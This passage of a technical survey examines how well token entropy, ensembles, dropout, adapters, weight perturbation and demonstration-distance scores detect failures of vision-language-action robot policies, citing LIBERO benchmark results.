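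A third dispute concerns the formula. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that conditional entropy and mutual information are incoherent as measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and question whether total uncertainty should be a sum. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists several properties that mutual information lacks. For instance, it is not highest under complete ignorance. If every probability of left is considered equally plausible, mutual information is 0.19 nats, much lower than the 0.69 of two models that are certain of opposite directions. It can also differ when the models' probabilities are equally far apart. Two models that give left a probability of 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020 nats, while two that give 0.8 and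 1.0 have 0.075.

One reply is to use variance and treat each option separately. If $p_c$ is the probability that a model gives to option $c$, then

$$\bar p_c(1-\bar p_c)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_c(1-p_c)\bigr]+\mathrm{Var}(p_c)$$

The second term, the epistemic part, is 0.01 for both pairs of models in the last example, which fixes the dependence on location. *An Isotropic Approach* claims that this version avoids the other violations too. However, this measure still gives complete ignorance a value of 0.083, below the 0.25 it gives two models that are certain of opposite outcomes.

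Taking the variance of the movement itself, which is common for continuous actions, has a worse flaw, because it can be zero even when the models disagree. Suppose one model splits evenly between 10.5 mm to the left and 10.5 mm to the right, and another always goes straight ahead. Both have an average sideways movement of zero, so the variance between their averages is zero, but their mutual information is 0.69 nats. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) makes the same point in general terms. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) finds that the two measures roughly match only when each model's prediction is close to a normal distribution with about the same spread everywhere.

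Critics also object that the formula requires a probability distribution over models, although the robot runs only one. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls mutual information a "fundamentally Bayesian object" for this reason and gives ensembles a frequentist interpretation instead. In practice, researchers usually compare models from a few training runs or random perturbations, so the size of the epistemic part depends on how they produced the models.

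In experiments, the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate. *An Isotropic Approach* cites work in which estimates of epistemic uncertainty fell to near-random performance once the data contained real ambiguity. Spread that should be aleatoric can also predict failures. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) compares the spread of repeated samples from one fixed flow-matching policy with disagreement among slightly altered copies of it. When objects were moved in LIBERO-Spatial, sample spread had an AUROC of 0.943 and disagreement had 0.961. On the Object suite, the AUROCs were 0.484 and 0.640. Both scores take the highest value in a rollout, so longer failed attempts may have inflated them.

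## Why robot policies fail with high confidence

High entropy leads to false alarms when several actions would work. Conversely, an entropy-based detector misses a failure when the policy's token probabilities stay as high as in a success. This can happen in several ways, but most of the studies that document them recorded what the robot did and not its token probabilities, so the link to confidence often has to be inferred.

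### The probability covers only the next movement

To see how a token probability differs from the chance of success, imagine a large pool of human attempts at a task, including failures. With $o$ for the image and instruction, $a$ for the action and $Y=1$ for success, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(Y=1\mid o,a)=P(Y=1\mid o)\;\frac{p(a\mid o,Y=1)}{p(a\mid o)}$$

Developers usually train on successful demonstrations, so the policy estimates only $p(a\mid o,Y=1)$, the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$ among successful attempts. Suppose a bowl stands so close to the table's edge that only 30% of attempts succeed, and people approach it from above in 95% of both successful and failed attempts. Approaching from above then succeeds 30% of the time, but a perfectly trained policy gives it a probability of 0.95.

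A policy can remain highly confident after the robot drops a bowl, because its training data may contain no examples of recovering from a drop. The arm is still on its usual path to the plate, and nearly every demonstrator continued from that point, so the policy can easily predict the same motion.

Zollo and Zemel attribute the worse calibration late in their rollouts to this local certainty, which can occur even when the robot is trying to recover from a failure that is already irreversible.

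A token score detects such a failure only if the failure makes the next movement hard to predict. Disagreement between models has the same weakness, because models trained on the same demonstrations can all predict the same next movement. Repeated sampling from one policy may not help either. In language models, *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to stay wrong when resampled from a low-entropy passage, while resampling the same answers from a high-entropy passage gave higher accuracy. If robot policies behave similarly, ten samples drawn at a confident mistake will mostly repeat it.

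### Replaying a trained motion

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in *LIBERO-Plus*, changing one aspect of LIBERO's scenes at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for four models that predict action tokens.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts in a different pose | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
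| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 70.3 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 63.9 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 34.3 |

Rewording the instruction lowered the ten models' success rates by 25 percentage points on average, a smaller drop than from any other change except a new background. To test whether this reflected a good grasp of language, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the Object suite hardly changed, and only the long tasks had a significant drop. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the original object.

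Models also seem to memorize object positions. Several, including $\pi_0$-FAST and UniVLA, lost little performance when extra objects appeared but much more when the target moved. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tests models by changing the objects, their positions, the instruction wording or the task, with 200 episodes for each combination of suite and change, according to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026). *LIBERO-PRO* concludes that LIBERO scores above 90% largely reflect rote memorization. OpenVLA's complete failure when objects swapped positions fits that conclusion.

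If a scene in the training data always comes with the same task, the image is enough to predict the movement and the instruction is redundant. *LangForce* (2026) trained one model with instructions and one without, and tested both on 24 simulated tasks. The model with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time, and the model without them 44.6%. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that several VLAs kept high success rates on LIBERO without instructions, and that when objects from the training tasks were present, the robot reverted to the motions it had learned for them.

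A robot can also take the opposite shortcut, selecting a familiar trajectory from the instruction alone without using the image to locate the object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes this as instruction-conditioned retrieval.

The problem also occurs on real robots. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) tested $\pi_0$-FAST on a Franka arm with four blocks around a bowl. On two of the commands, to pick up the green cube or the blue rectangular block and place it in the bowl, the robot picked the wrong block every time. When a user inserted action tokens that pointed towards the correct block, it succeeded every time. Less than a quarter of the tokens came from the user, so the arm could make the movement but had been choosing the wrong target.

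Some robot models now exceed these figures. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on all of LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above $\pi_{0.5}$, although viewpoint changes and large rearrangements remain difficult. Neither model generates its actions as autoregressive tokens.

None of these studies reports token probabilities for the failed attempts, but the effect of ignoring an instruction can be worked out. If the instruction has no influence, then for an image $v$ and two instructions $l$ and $l'$,

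$$p(a\mid v,l)=p(a\mid v,l')$$

Suppose a policy ignores its instruction, and the robot runs the same scenes with the original instruction, where it succeeds, and with a different one, where it fails. Every token probability is the same in both cases, so any token score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for detecting the failures. Disagreement between models that learned the same shortcut is also the same in both cases. Averaging over paraphrases, as in Zollo and Zemel's prompt ensembles, cannot help either, because the policy gives the same answer to every paraphrase.

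A monitor could instead compare the policy's action with the one it would choose for a blank instruction, a contrast some methods already use to strengthen the influence of language. If the two actions are the same, the instruction is not affecting the movement. However, the monitor would also raise an alarm on trained tasks that the robot completes without needing the instruction, as OpenVLA-OFT does on the Object suite.

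Moved objects are easier to notice because they change the image, which can also change the token probabilities. Models that agreed on the training layouts may disagree on the new one. Lee and Har's results with moved objects in the Spatial suite are consistent with this, although they tested a flow-matching policy.

### Acting as if the task were going to plan

A robot can miss its grasp, move to the goal empty-handed and stop there. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call this false completion in *ReViP*. The models they studied have no output for "done", so the researchers assume a robot is declaring the task complete when it makes no further significant movement, then check whether the goal is visibly met.

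They reproduced the problem on a real arm running $\pi_0$, whose inputs include the robot's own joint and gripper readings. They closed the gripper too early, next to a cup, so that the readings matched a successful grasp but the camera showed the cup still on the table. The robot went on to the goal without the cup in 46 of 50 trials and returned to the cup in the other four. When they replaced these readings with zeros, the robot returned to the cup in 33 of 50 trials, but its success rate in normal use fell from 70% to 40%.

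Li and colleagues built eight simulated test tasks on LIBERO. In five, the simulator forces the gripper open after the robot has held it closed for a fixed time, so the object falls. In two, the target and a similar object trade places, and in one, the target and the goal both move. The averages below come from the success rates on each task.

| Model | Object dropped (5 tasks) | Objects swapped (2 tasks) | Target and goal moved (1 task) |
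|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 13% | 0% | 12% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 25% | 6% | 18% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 37% | 40% | 84% |
| $\pi_0$ | 38% | 15% | 70% |
| *ReViP* | 62% | 37% | 84% |

Li and colleagues attribute false completion to excessive reliance on the robot's own readings. This cannot explain OpenVLA's results, because OpenVLA receives only an image and an instruction, yet it has the lowest success rate in every column. It may fail partly because, with a single image, it cannot compare the empty gripper with the bowl it held a moment earlier. The benchmark also counts successes, not false completions, so in some of the first column's failures the robot may have noticed the drop but failed to pick the object up again in the 30 to 50 extra steps it was allowed.

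The study does not report the policy's confidence. A token score would probably miss most false completions, as with the dropped bowl. Copies of the policy that rely on the same readings would probably agree with each other.

The masking experiment suggests that comparing the policy with and without its readings would be more useful. If the two versions behaved independently at the rates measured on the real arm, they would choose different directions in about 63% of such trials ($0.92\times0.66+0.08\times0.34$). But the version without readings is much worse at the task, so the two would probably also choose different directions often when nothing was wrong.

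To reduce such failures, *ReViP* uses a separate vision-language model to describe the scene (for example, that the robot is not holding the cream cheese) and passes the description's internal features to the policy. This raised the average success rate over the eight tasks from 36% for $\pi_0$ to 59%. The image therefore contained useful evidence of the failure that $\pi_0$ did not use.

### Softmax far from the training data

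The softmax function can express a preference among the 256 bins but has no option for "none of these". It depends only on the differences between logits, because adding a constant $c$ to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_k+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}}=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax gives the first bin a probability of 0.987 whether the logits are 12, 7 and 7 or 2, −3 and −3. If an unfamiliar scene lowered all the logits by the same amount, the probabilities would not change. Cross-entropy training also sets no target for images unlike those in the training data, so nothing forces the model to spread probability more evenly across the bins for such images.

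In their paper on flow-matching policies, Römer and colleagues cite *SAFE* in writing that robot policies tend to "confidently execute erratic actions" in unfamiliar scenes. They caution that an unfamiliar scene does not reliably signal failure for modern policies, which can succeed in many new situations.

Direct measurements of token entropy in unfamiliar conditions are scarce. Chan and Kao made one by inserting two steering tokens that $\pi_0$-FAST had not generated, in 20 scenes and four directions. Entropy was fairly low for the next token, giving little sign of the intervention, then rose sharply for the token after that and fell again towards the end of the sequence. The initial low entropy is not necessarily a mistake, since the first two tokens of a compressed chunk may largely determine the third.

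A score can also respond to unfamiliar actions without indicating danger. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) tested signals for deciding when a policy should refrain from acting. When candidate actions were created by adding random noise, a proxy for the policy's confidence had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise but only −0.05 with violations, the outcomes the method is meant to prevent. Disagreement among the candidates had a correlation of −0.01 with violations. When the candidates were sampled from OpenVLA-OFT's action tokens instead, the two signals' correlations with violations were −0.25 and −0.20, compared with −0.40 for a trained predictor. Both signals were weak in each test, but less so when the variation came from token sampling.

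Disagreement between separately trained models is most likely to reveal confident failures in unfamiliar scenes. The training data push the models toward similar predictions in familiar scenes but not in unfamiliar ones, so their predictions can diverge even when each has low entropy. The models can still agree on a wrong action if they share a pretrained backbone or have learned the same shortcut.

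### Slips and weak grasps

Some failures have causes that the camera cannot capture, such as a slippery surface or an unexpectedly heavy object. If a firm grasp and a weak one produce the same image, the policy gives both the same token probabilities, and adding more models with the same inputs cannot distinguish the two grasps either.

Suppose 100 grasps look identical and 90 of them hold. The best possible forecast before lifting is a 0.9 chance of success for each. That forecast has an AUROC of 0.5, and no token or disagreement score computed from the same image can do better.

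The closest measured case to a real slip is the forced drop in Li and colleagues' benchmark. The simulator opens the gripper on a fixed trigger, so no score could predict which attempts will have a drop. After the drop, the object is usually in view, so the failure is detectable in principle. The hardest case was a bowl dropped inside a cabinet, where the view is limited. OpenVLA recovered in 2% of attempts and $\pi_0$-FAST in 58%. A real slip may be more gradual than a gripper opening, which would give the camera more time to capture it.

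Better sensors can reveal some hidden causes of failure. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera and left only the wrist camera, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. The researchers attribute this to the wrist camera's close-up view of shapes and contact. A force or touch sensor could provide evidence of a weak grasp before the object moves, but it would improve a token score only if the policy received the sensor's readings and had learned to act on them.

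### Training on the policy's own confidence

Developers may also train a policy to be confident. In *Trust Your Instincts*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) present T²VLA, which improves a policy by reinforcement learning without telling it whether it succeeded. They start from 2,000 rollouts of OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO, in which success rates were higher when the chosen actions had a higher average log-probability.

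In each training round, the policy makes eight attempts per instruction, and the most confident one becomes the "expert". The method also keeps the five most confident experts from earlier rounds. It rewards each attempt for how closely its movements match these experts, after stretching or compressing time so that a slow attempt can match a fast one. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the original. Average success on LIBERO rose from 91.0% to 97.2%, and from 86.5% to 95.3% on the long tasks.

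Chen and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of using confidence itself as the reward. On the long tasks, success rose to about 90% around the 60th epoch and then fell to 84 or 85%, below where it started. They explain this by noting that successful attempts with lower confidence were penalized. There is a more basic problem too. If a policy samples from its own distribution $\pi$, the expected log-probability of a token is the negative of its entropy:

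$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[\ln\pi(a\mid o)\bigr]=-H(\pi)$$

Rewarding a policy for confidence rewards low entropy, whatever the robot does. A policy that always repeated the same useless movement would get the maximum reward. Its confidence would be equally high in every rollout, so that confidence couldn't be used to detect failures.

T²VLA avoids much of this problem because it uses confidence only to choose which attempts to imitate. During training on the Spatial suite, the correlation between confidence and success rose from 0.58 at the start to 0.80 at step 100 and 0.86 at step 200. Chen and colleagues saw no overconfidence emerging within that period.

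This is encouraging, but it does not show that confidence can still be used to detect failures. For individual rollouts, which either succeed or fail, a correlation of 0.86 would require the average confidence of successes and failures to differ by at least 3.4 standard deviations, if both groups have the same spread. With normally distributed scores, the AUROC would be above 0.99. Token scores have given weak results elsewhere, so the correlation was probably calculated across groups of rollouts with similar confidence. Averaging within each group removes most of the noise present when a monitor scores a single rollout.

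The score also covers complete attempts, including everything after a failure, so it does not measure whether a warning would have come in time. A threshold chosen before training would probably not work afterwards, because the log-probabilities drift as the policy changes, which is why Chen and colleagues rescale them. Even with a new threshold, most alarms could be false because failures would be rare. At a success rate of 97.2%, if a detector caught half of all failures and flagged 10% of successes, only about 13% of its alarms would be correct.

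T²VLA fails when the policy starts out weak. After training on a single demonstration per task, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 17.3% of long tasks, and T²VLA reduced this to 11.0%. In one batch of eight attempts, the most confident was one that stopped early. Chen and colleagues suggest that a weak policy is more certain in the familiar first stage of a task and less certain as it gets further. If so, token confidence can fall in unfamiliar situations, as failure monitoring requires, but a robot that never gets past the first stage may look more confident than one making progress.

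Training on successful and failed rollouts can make confidence more informative. On LIBERO-10, *CalVLA* measured the AUROC of OpenVLA's own confidence, averaging scores taken after 130 and 260 steps. It was 0.449 before this training, no better than guessing, and 0.733 after. Average task success fell from 58% to 55%. Measuring AUROC before and after T²VLA's training would show directly whether that training preserves the signal.

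A disagreement score could compare the trained policy with the frozen copy that T²VLA already keeps. A large difference would show where training had changed the robot's behaviour, but not whether the change was an improvement. Two copies that went through the same training could share any false confidence it produced.

### How many failures stay confident throughout?

Zollo and Zemel's wine-bottle example and Tang and colleagues' window-score results suggest that at least some failures involve a temporary rise in uncertainty.

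No study covered here measures what share of failures lacks any such rise, but Tang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. Take a failure as confident throughout if its window score never exceeds the level that 10% of successes exceed. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, the share of failures below that level is

$$\text{missed}=\Phi\bigl(1.28-\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})\bigr)$$

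where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the tuned scores, this gives 19% on Spatial, 45% on LIBERO-10, 51% on Goal and 55% on Object. Weighted by the number of failures in each suite, the average is about 45%.

This figure probably underestimates the share of failures without an early warning, because Tang and colleagues' scores include the steps after the robot failed. A token score at chance level, like OpenVLA's in *SAFE*, would leave 90% of failures below the same threshold. That figure is probably too high, because cutting the runs to equal length may have removed many of the failures.

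Park and colleagues may already have the data to better estimate the share of failures that occur with high confidence: annotated failure times and token scores for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10. Comparing entropy in the seconds before each annotated failure with entropy at the same stage of successful attempts would measure that share directly, at least for that suite.

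## Ensembles, dropout and perturbed copies of large policies

Separately trained policies tend to agree where demonstrations are plentiful. Where they are scarce, each policy's prediction depends on arbitrary factors such as its starting weights and the order of its training data, so disagreement between policies can reveal a mistake that a single policy makes with high confidence.

A deep ensemble is a set of $M$ networks trained on the same data and treated as samples from all the networks that would fit it. The mutual information between the action and the choice of network estimates epistemic uncertainty. This estimate cannot exceed $\ln M$, which is 0.69 nats for two networks and 1.61 for five.

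In an autoregressive policy, each token's distribution depends on the tokens before it, so the copies are comparable only if they all receive the same earlier tokens. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), a study of language models that write code, every model in the group scores every program, whichever model wrote it. In a robot monitor, one copy could choose the seven tokens, and the others could then compute the probability of that sequence. Scoring a finished sequence takes one pass through the network instead of one per token.

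The same study notes that most tokens in a program are brackets, indentation and keywords, on which the models trivially agree. Averaging over all tokens would dilute the signal from the few informative ones, much as OpenVLA's predictable gripper token dilutes an average over its action tokens.

### What five copies of OpenVLA cost

OpenVLA has seven billion weights, so at two bytes per weight, one copy takes 14 GB and an ensemble of five takes 70 GB. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, enough for only one copy, so the ensemble would need five cards. Storing the weights in 4 bits would shrink the five copies to about 17.5 GB. In Zollo and Zemel's rollouts, 4-bit weights lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 0.6 to 4.6 percentage points, depending on the suite.

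Even with quantization, every copy in an ensemble has to compute each command. OpenVLA takes about a sixth of a second per command, so five copies running one after another on the same GPU would take about 0.8 seconds. Developers would also have to fine-tune five models for every new robot or set of tasks.

Researchers can build an ensemble without repeating pretraining by fine-tuning one pretrained policy several times. Römer and colleagues did this for flow-matching policies, changing only the random order of the data. Because the copies start from the same pretrained weights, they may share the same gaps in knowledge. The methods below use fewer resources and share most or all of the weights.

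### Dropout at run time

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network does not depend on any single one. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this at run time. A monitor runs the policy several times on the same image, with different units missing each time, and measures how much the predictions differ. Valle and colleagues describe it as a practical approximation that takes much less computation than full Bayesian inference. It needs only one set of weights, but each prediction still requires a full pass through the network.

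Lee and Har argue that dropout is a poor fit for pretrained VLAs that did not train with it. Römer and colleagues list it among the methods developers can apply directly at test time to most architectures. Both are right in a sense, since any network will run with units missing, but the resulting spread may not reflect a lack of knowledge.

Suppose dropout removes each component of the last hidden state $h$ with probability $\rho$ and scales up the rest to compensate. If $W$ is the matrix that turns $h$ into logits, the variance of logit $z_k$ is

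$$\mathrm{Var}(z_k)=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\sum_j W_{kj}^2\,h_j^2$$

This formula does not measure how many demonstrations resembled the current scene. Training with dropout discourages weights that make the variance large on familiar inputs, so a large variance can indicate an unfamiliar input. If a network was trained without dropout, its predictions may vary widely even in scenes it handles well, because the monitor's dropout disrupts its computation.

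Dropout takes less computation when it is applied only before the last layer. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language models that score text, describes adding a dropout layer there and sampling several masks for each input while running the backbone only once. For OpenVLA, each further mask would repeat a multiplication with about one million weights ($4096\times256$) instead of seven billion. Developers would still need to fine-tune the policy with the dropout layer in place. All the masks also start from the same hidden state, so if the backbone gives a full and an empty gripper the same representation, any given mask produces the same output for both.

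Lee and Har did not include dropout among their baselines, and *RewardUQ* does not test robots, so neither study shows how well dropout would detect a robot's failures.

### Several adapters on one backbone

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. It freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices. An ensemble can share the frozen weights and give each member its own correction:

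$$W^{(k)}=W_0+B_kA_k$$

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a correction of rank 32, $A_k$ and $B_k$ together contain 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% of the original. Five adapted versions of OpenVLA would therefore take up roughly 15 GB instead of 70 GB. They still need almost as much computation as five full copies. Each adapter changes the activations from the first adapted layer onwards, so those layers have to run once per adapter. A graphics card can process the five versions as a batch, which reduces the delay if the card has spare capacity.

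A group of adapters is only useful if the adapters differ, and *POETS* (2026), which trains such groups on a language model, found two ways to make them more diverse. Raising the adapter rank from 16 to 256 consistently increased the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them, which equals the mutual information for two equally weighted models. Randomly weighting the training examples for each adapter, with weights drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, also increased diversity. For each adapter, about 37% of the examples get zero weight and some of the others count more than once.

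LIBERO has 50 demonstrations per task, and an adapter trained this way would not use about 18 of them, which could lower its success rate. The amount of disagreement also depends on choices such as rank and weighting, so an alarm threshold would be valid only for the settings used to calibrate it.

*POETS* saves computation by adapting only the last layer, so all ensemble members share one pass through the backbone. This approach has the same weakness as last-layer dropout. The adapter studies above use autoregressive language models, not robot policies.

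### Random low-rank changes to the weights

Lee and Har skip the training altogether. Their method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), creates slightly altered copies of a finished policy and measures how much their actions differ:

1. For each selected weight matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs, draw two thin matrices $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ of rank 64 from a standard normal distribution and add their scaled product to the original weights:

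$$W^{(k)}=W_0+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,A^{(k)}\bigl(B^{(k)}\bigr)^{\!\top}$$

2. Make four altered copies this way and keep them fixed for the whole episode, so that each behaves like one consistent policy.
3. At each planning step, run the original and the four copies on the same input. If the policy starts from random noise, give all five the same noise.
4. Compute the variance of the five predicted values for each action dimension and future time step, and average these variances.
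5. Average the result over the latest five planning steps and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

Only the original policy controls the robot. The threshold, set by the conformal rule for a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, is the second-highest of the peak scores from 50 successful rollouts in the unchanged simulator.

The added noise does not depend on the training data. For an input $h$ to an altered matrix, the noise changes each output by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2\,r\,\|h\|^2/d_{\text{in}}$, where $r$ is the rank. This variance is therefore the same for familiar and unfamiliar inputs of equal norm. PFD works only if later layers dampen the change in familiar scenes and amplify it in unfamiliar ones, which has to be shown by experiment.

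The main experiments used $\pi_{0.5}$, a flow-matching policy, in 6,000 rollouts on twelve altered suites from LIBERO-PRO. The table gives the average AUROC for each kind of change. The last column is for FIPER's entropy, computed from the positions in five sampled action chunks.

| Change | PFD | Variance of five samples | Entropy of sampled positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects moved | 0.836 | 0.774 | 0.765 |
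| Surroundings altered | 0.843 | 0.786 | 0.874 |
| Objects' appearance altered | 0.919 | 0.883 | 0.889 |
| All twelve suites | 0.866 | 0.814 | 0.843 |

PFD beat the variance of samples on all twelve suites. Since both scores use five predictions and the same variance formula, altering the weights seems to add information that resampling the noise does not. PFD and entropy each did better on six suites, with entropy ahead on all three versions of LIBERO-10. One very low value, 0.428 on the Object suite with moved objects, lowers entropy's average.

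At the calibrated threshold, PFD had an average balanced accuracy of 0.760, compared with 0.712 for the variance of samples and 0.706 for entropy. Its alarms came on average 56% of the way through the failed rollouts it caught.

Most of the benefit comes from the first altered copy. The original model and one copy reached an average AUROC of 0.852. A second copy raised it to 0.860, and the fourth brought it to 0.866. A robot with little computing power could therefore run only one extra pass.

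Lee and Har call the method training-free, but its strength $\sigma$ needs tuning. They chose 0.6 for $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation and 0.05 for OpenVLA-OFT. On a real arm, with $\pi_{0.5}$ fine-tuned to put a cup in a box, the AUROC was 0.750 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.400 at $\sigma = 0.3$, so the simulation setting would probably have been useless there. They found the right value using 30 rollouts, including 10 failures, a kind of data the method otherwise doesn't need.

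Using the tuned strength, Lee and Har tested the arm on a cup of a new colour in 50 rollouts, of which 30 succeeded and 20 failed. PFD reached an AUROC of 0.862, ahead of both sampling scores (0.803 and 0.716). A detector trained to recognize unfamiliar internal features did better, at 0.948. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure may be more closely linked in a narrow, single-task setup.

The study does not test any policy that outputs action tokens. OpenVLA-OFT appears only in the tuning of $\sigma$, and the version used outputs continuous values. The study does not include a comparison with token entropy, because neither model has action-token probabilities. It also does not report latency.

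Applying PFD to an autoregressive policy would require changing step 4. Suppose the original model gives left a probability of 51% and right 49%, and an altered copy gives the reverse. With greedy decoding, the two commands point in opposite directions and the variance is large, although the models almost agree and the mutual information is only 0.0002 nats. A monitor for a token policy should therefore compare the distributions rather than the decoded commands, or it would raise alarms wherever two good options are nearly tied.

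### An altered copy against a second trained policy

Römer and colleagues measured what is lost by replacing a trained ensemble with altered weights. Their policies use flow matching, which moves a random starting point towards an action by following a learned velocity. They compare two policies by letting both compute the velocity at the same intermediate points. For ideal velocity fields $u^1$ and $u^2$, the divergence between the two action distributions is

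$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^1\,\|\,p^2)=\int_0^1\frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_s\sim p^1_s}\bigl\|u^1_s(x_s)-u^2_s(x_s)\bigr\|^2\,ds$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished action). The weight $s/(1-s)$ is 1 at the halfway point and 9 at $s=0.9$, so differences near the end count most. The velocity-field disagreement (VFD) score approximates this integral using a few values of $s$.

VFD with two policies had an average balanced accuracy of 0.72, eight points above the best alternative, across a simple simulated pushing task, LIBERO-Plus and three tasks on a real arm. The table shows how versions that need less computation performed on the real arm.

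| Version | Points in $s$ | Starting noises | Balanced accuracy | Added time | Total relative to the policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained policies | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms | 2.48× |
| Two trained policies | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms | 1.53× |
| Two trained policies | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms | 1.29× |
| Two trained policies | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms | 1.19× |
| One policy and a copy with random noise in its weights | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms | 1.17× |

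The altered copy scored only two points lower than a trained second policy in the same setting, which is about the variation between training runs. It saved only 3 ms, since both methods have to run a second model. The main saving is that the altered copy needs no fine-tuning.

A second policy adds only 19% to the computation time here because it evaluates the velocity at a single point, while the first takes ten steps to produce an action. These timings do not apply to OpenVLA, because a second copy would have to process the image and instruction with its full seven-billion-weight network.

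### Distance from the demonstrations

Bayesian methods can also estimate epistemic uncertainty from one finished policy without running altered copies. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, from October 2026, attaches a small scoring function to SmolVLA, the flow-matching model from the earlier comparison of entropy and disagreement. The function estimates how well the training demonstrations cover the current situation:

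1. Run the frozen policy on observations from its own demonstrations and store an internal feature vector for each.
2. Rescale the vectors so that no direction dominates the distances between them.
3. For a new observation with feature vector $z$, compute its similarity to every stored vector, where $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance:

$$k(z,z')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

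4. Combine the similarities into a variance between 0 and 1, where $Z$ holds the stored vectors and $K$ their similarities to each other:

$$u(z)=1-k(z,Z)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z)$$

This is the variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model of unknown functions. With $\lambda=0.001$ and a single stored observation, a new observation scores 0.001 if it is identical to the stored one and 0.75 if their similarity is 0.5. Adding a second stored observation, equally close on the opposite side, lowers the 0.75 to about 0.53. An observation unlike any in the demonstrations scores nearly 1. The formula uses no actions or success labels, and the fit takes well under a second on a graphics card.

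The developers tested two versions. The first reads the output of the vision-language backbone, which the policy computes anyway. The second reads the hidden state of the network that generates the actions, which means running nine of that network's ten steps again. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes with the first version, 8.9 with the second and 38.8 with VFD, which needs two policies. The gap would probably be smaller with the stripped-down VFD that added only 32 ms in Römer and colleagues' test.

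The two versions ranked whole tasks about as well as VFD, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.75 against 0.75 for VFD. Predicting from the first image which attempts at the same task will fail is harder. On that test, the two versions had AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.61, against 0.55 for VFD, while scores based on entropy stayed near or below chance. About 44% of the variance in outcomes on that test came from differences between repeated runs of the same starting situation, which no score computed from the starting image can predict.

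When the developers disturbed the inputs, for example by blacking out the wrist camera or rewording the instruction, the AUROCs rose to 0.76 and 0.79, and VFD's rose to 0.75. Some disturbances were easy to detect but harmless. Image noise, for example, raised the score of a version that read only the wrist camera but left the robot's success rate unchanged.

In one test, the developers paired a familiar scene with a familiar instruction from another task, whose objects were absent from the scene. Versions of the detector that used only the camera images or only the instruction did no better than chance, because each input was familiar on its own. The two versions that used the policy's combined features detected the mismatch with AUROCs of 0.93 and 1.00, and VFD reached 0.97. Distance from the demonstrations can therefore reveal an unfamiliar combination even if the policy ignores its instruction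 and every copy would choose the same habitual movement.

The experiments do not include an autoregressive policy or action-token entropy. OpenVLA has hidden states that could be used the same way. The closest evidence is *SAFE*'s feature-distance score, which did better on OpenVLA than any token score. However, that score used failed rollouts as well as successful ones.

The Laplace approximation is another way to add Bayesian uncertainty after training. It replaces the trained weights with a normal distribution centred on them. The distribution is narrow in directions where a small change to the weights would make the fit to the training data much worse, and wide where the data hardly constrain the weights. This makes it more informative in principle than random noise of a fixed size. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) applies the approximation to the last layer of pretrained flow-based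 robot policies.

For a token policy, the same treatment of the last layer would give each logit a variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(z_k)=h^{\top}\Sigma_k\,h$$

where $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance of the weights that produce logit $k$. Two scenes with identical logits have identical token entropy, but their variances could differ if only one hidden state resembled the training data. This could help with the inability of softmax to express that an input is unfamiliar, and it would need only one pass through the backbone.

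### Rewording the instruction

Zollo and Zemel vary the instruction instead of the weights, and they tested this method on autoregressive robot policies. They treat the exact wording as an irrelevant detail and average over it:

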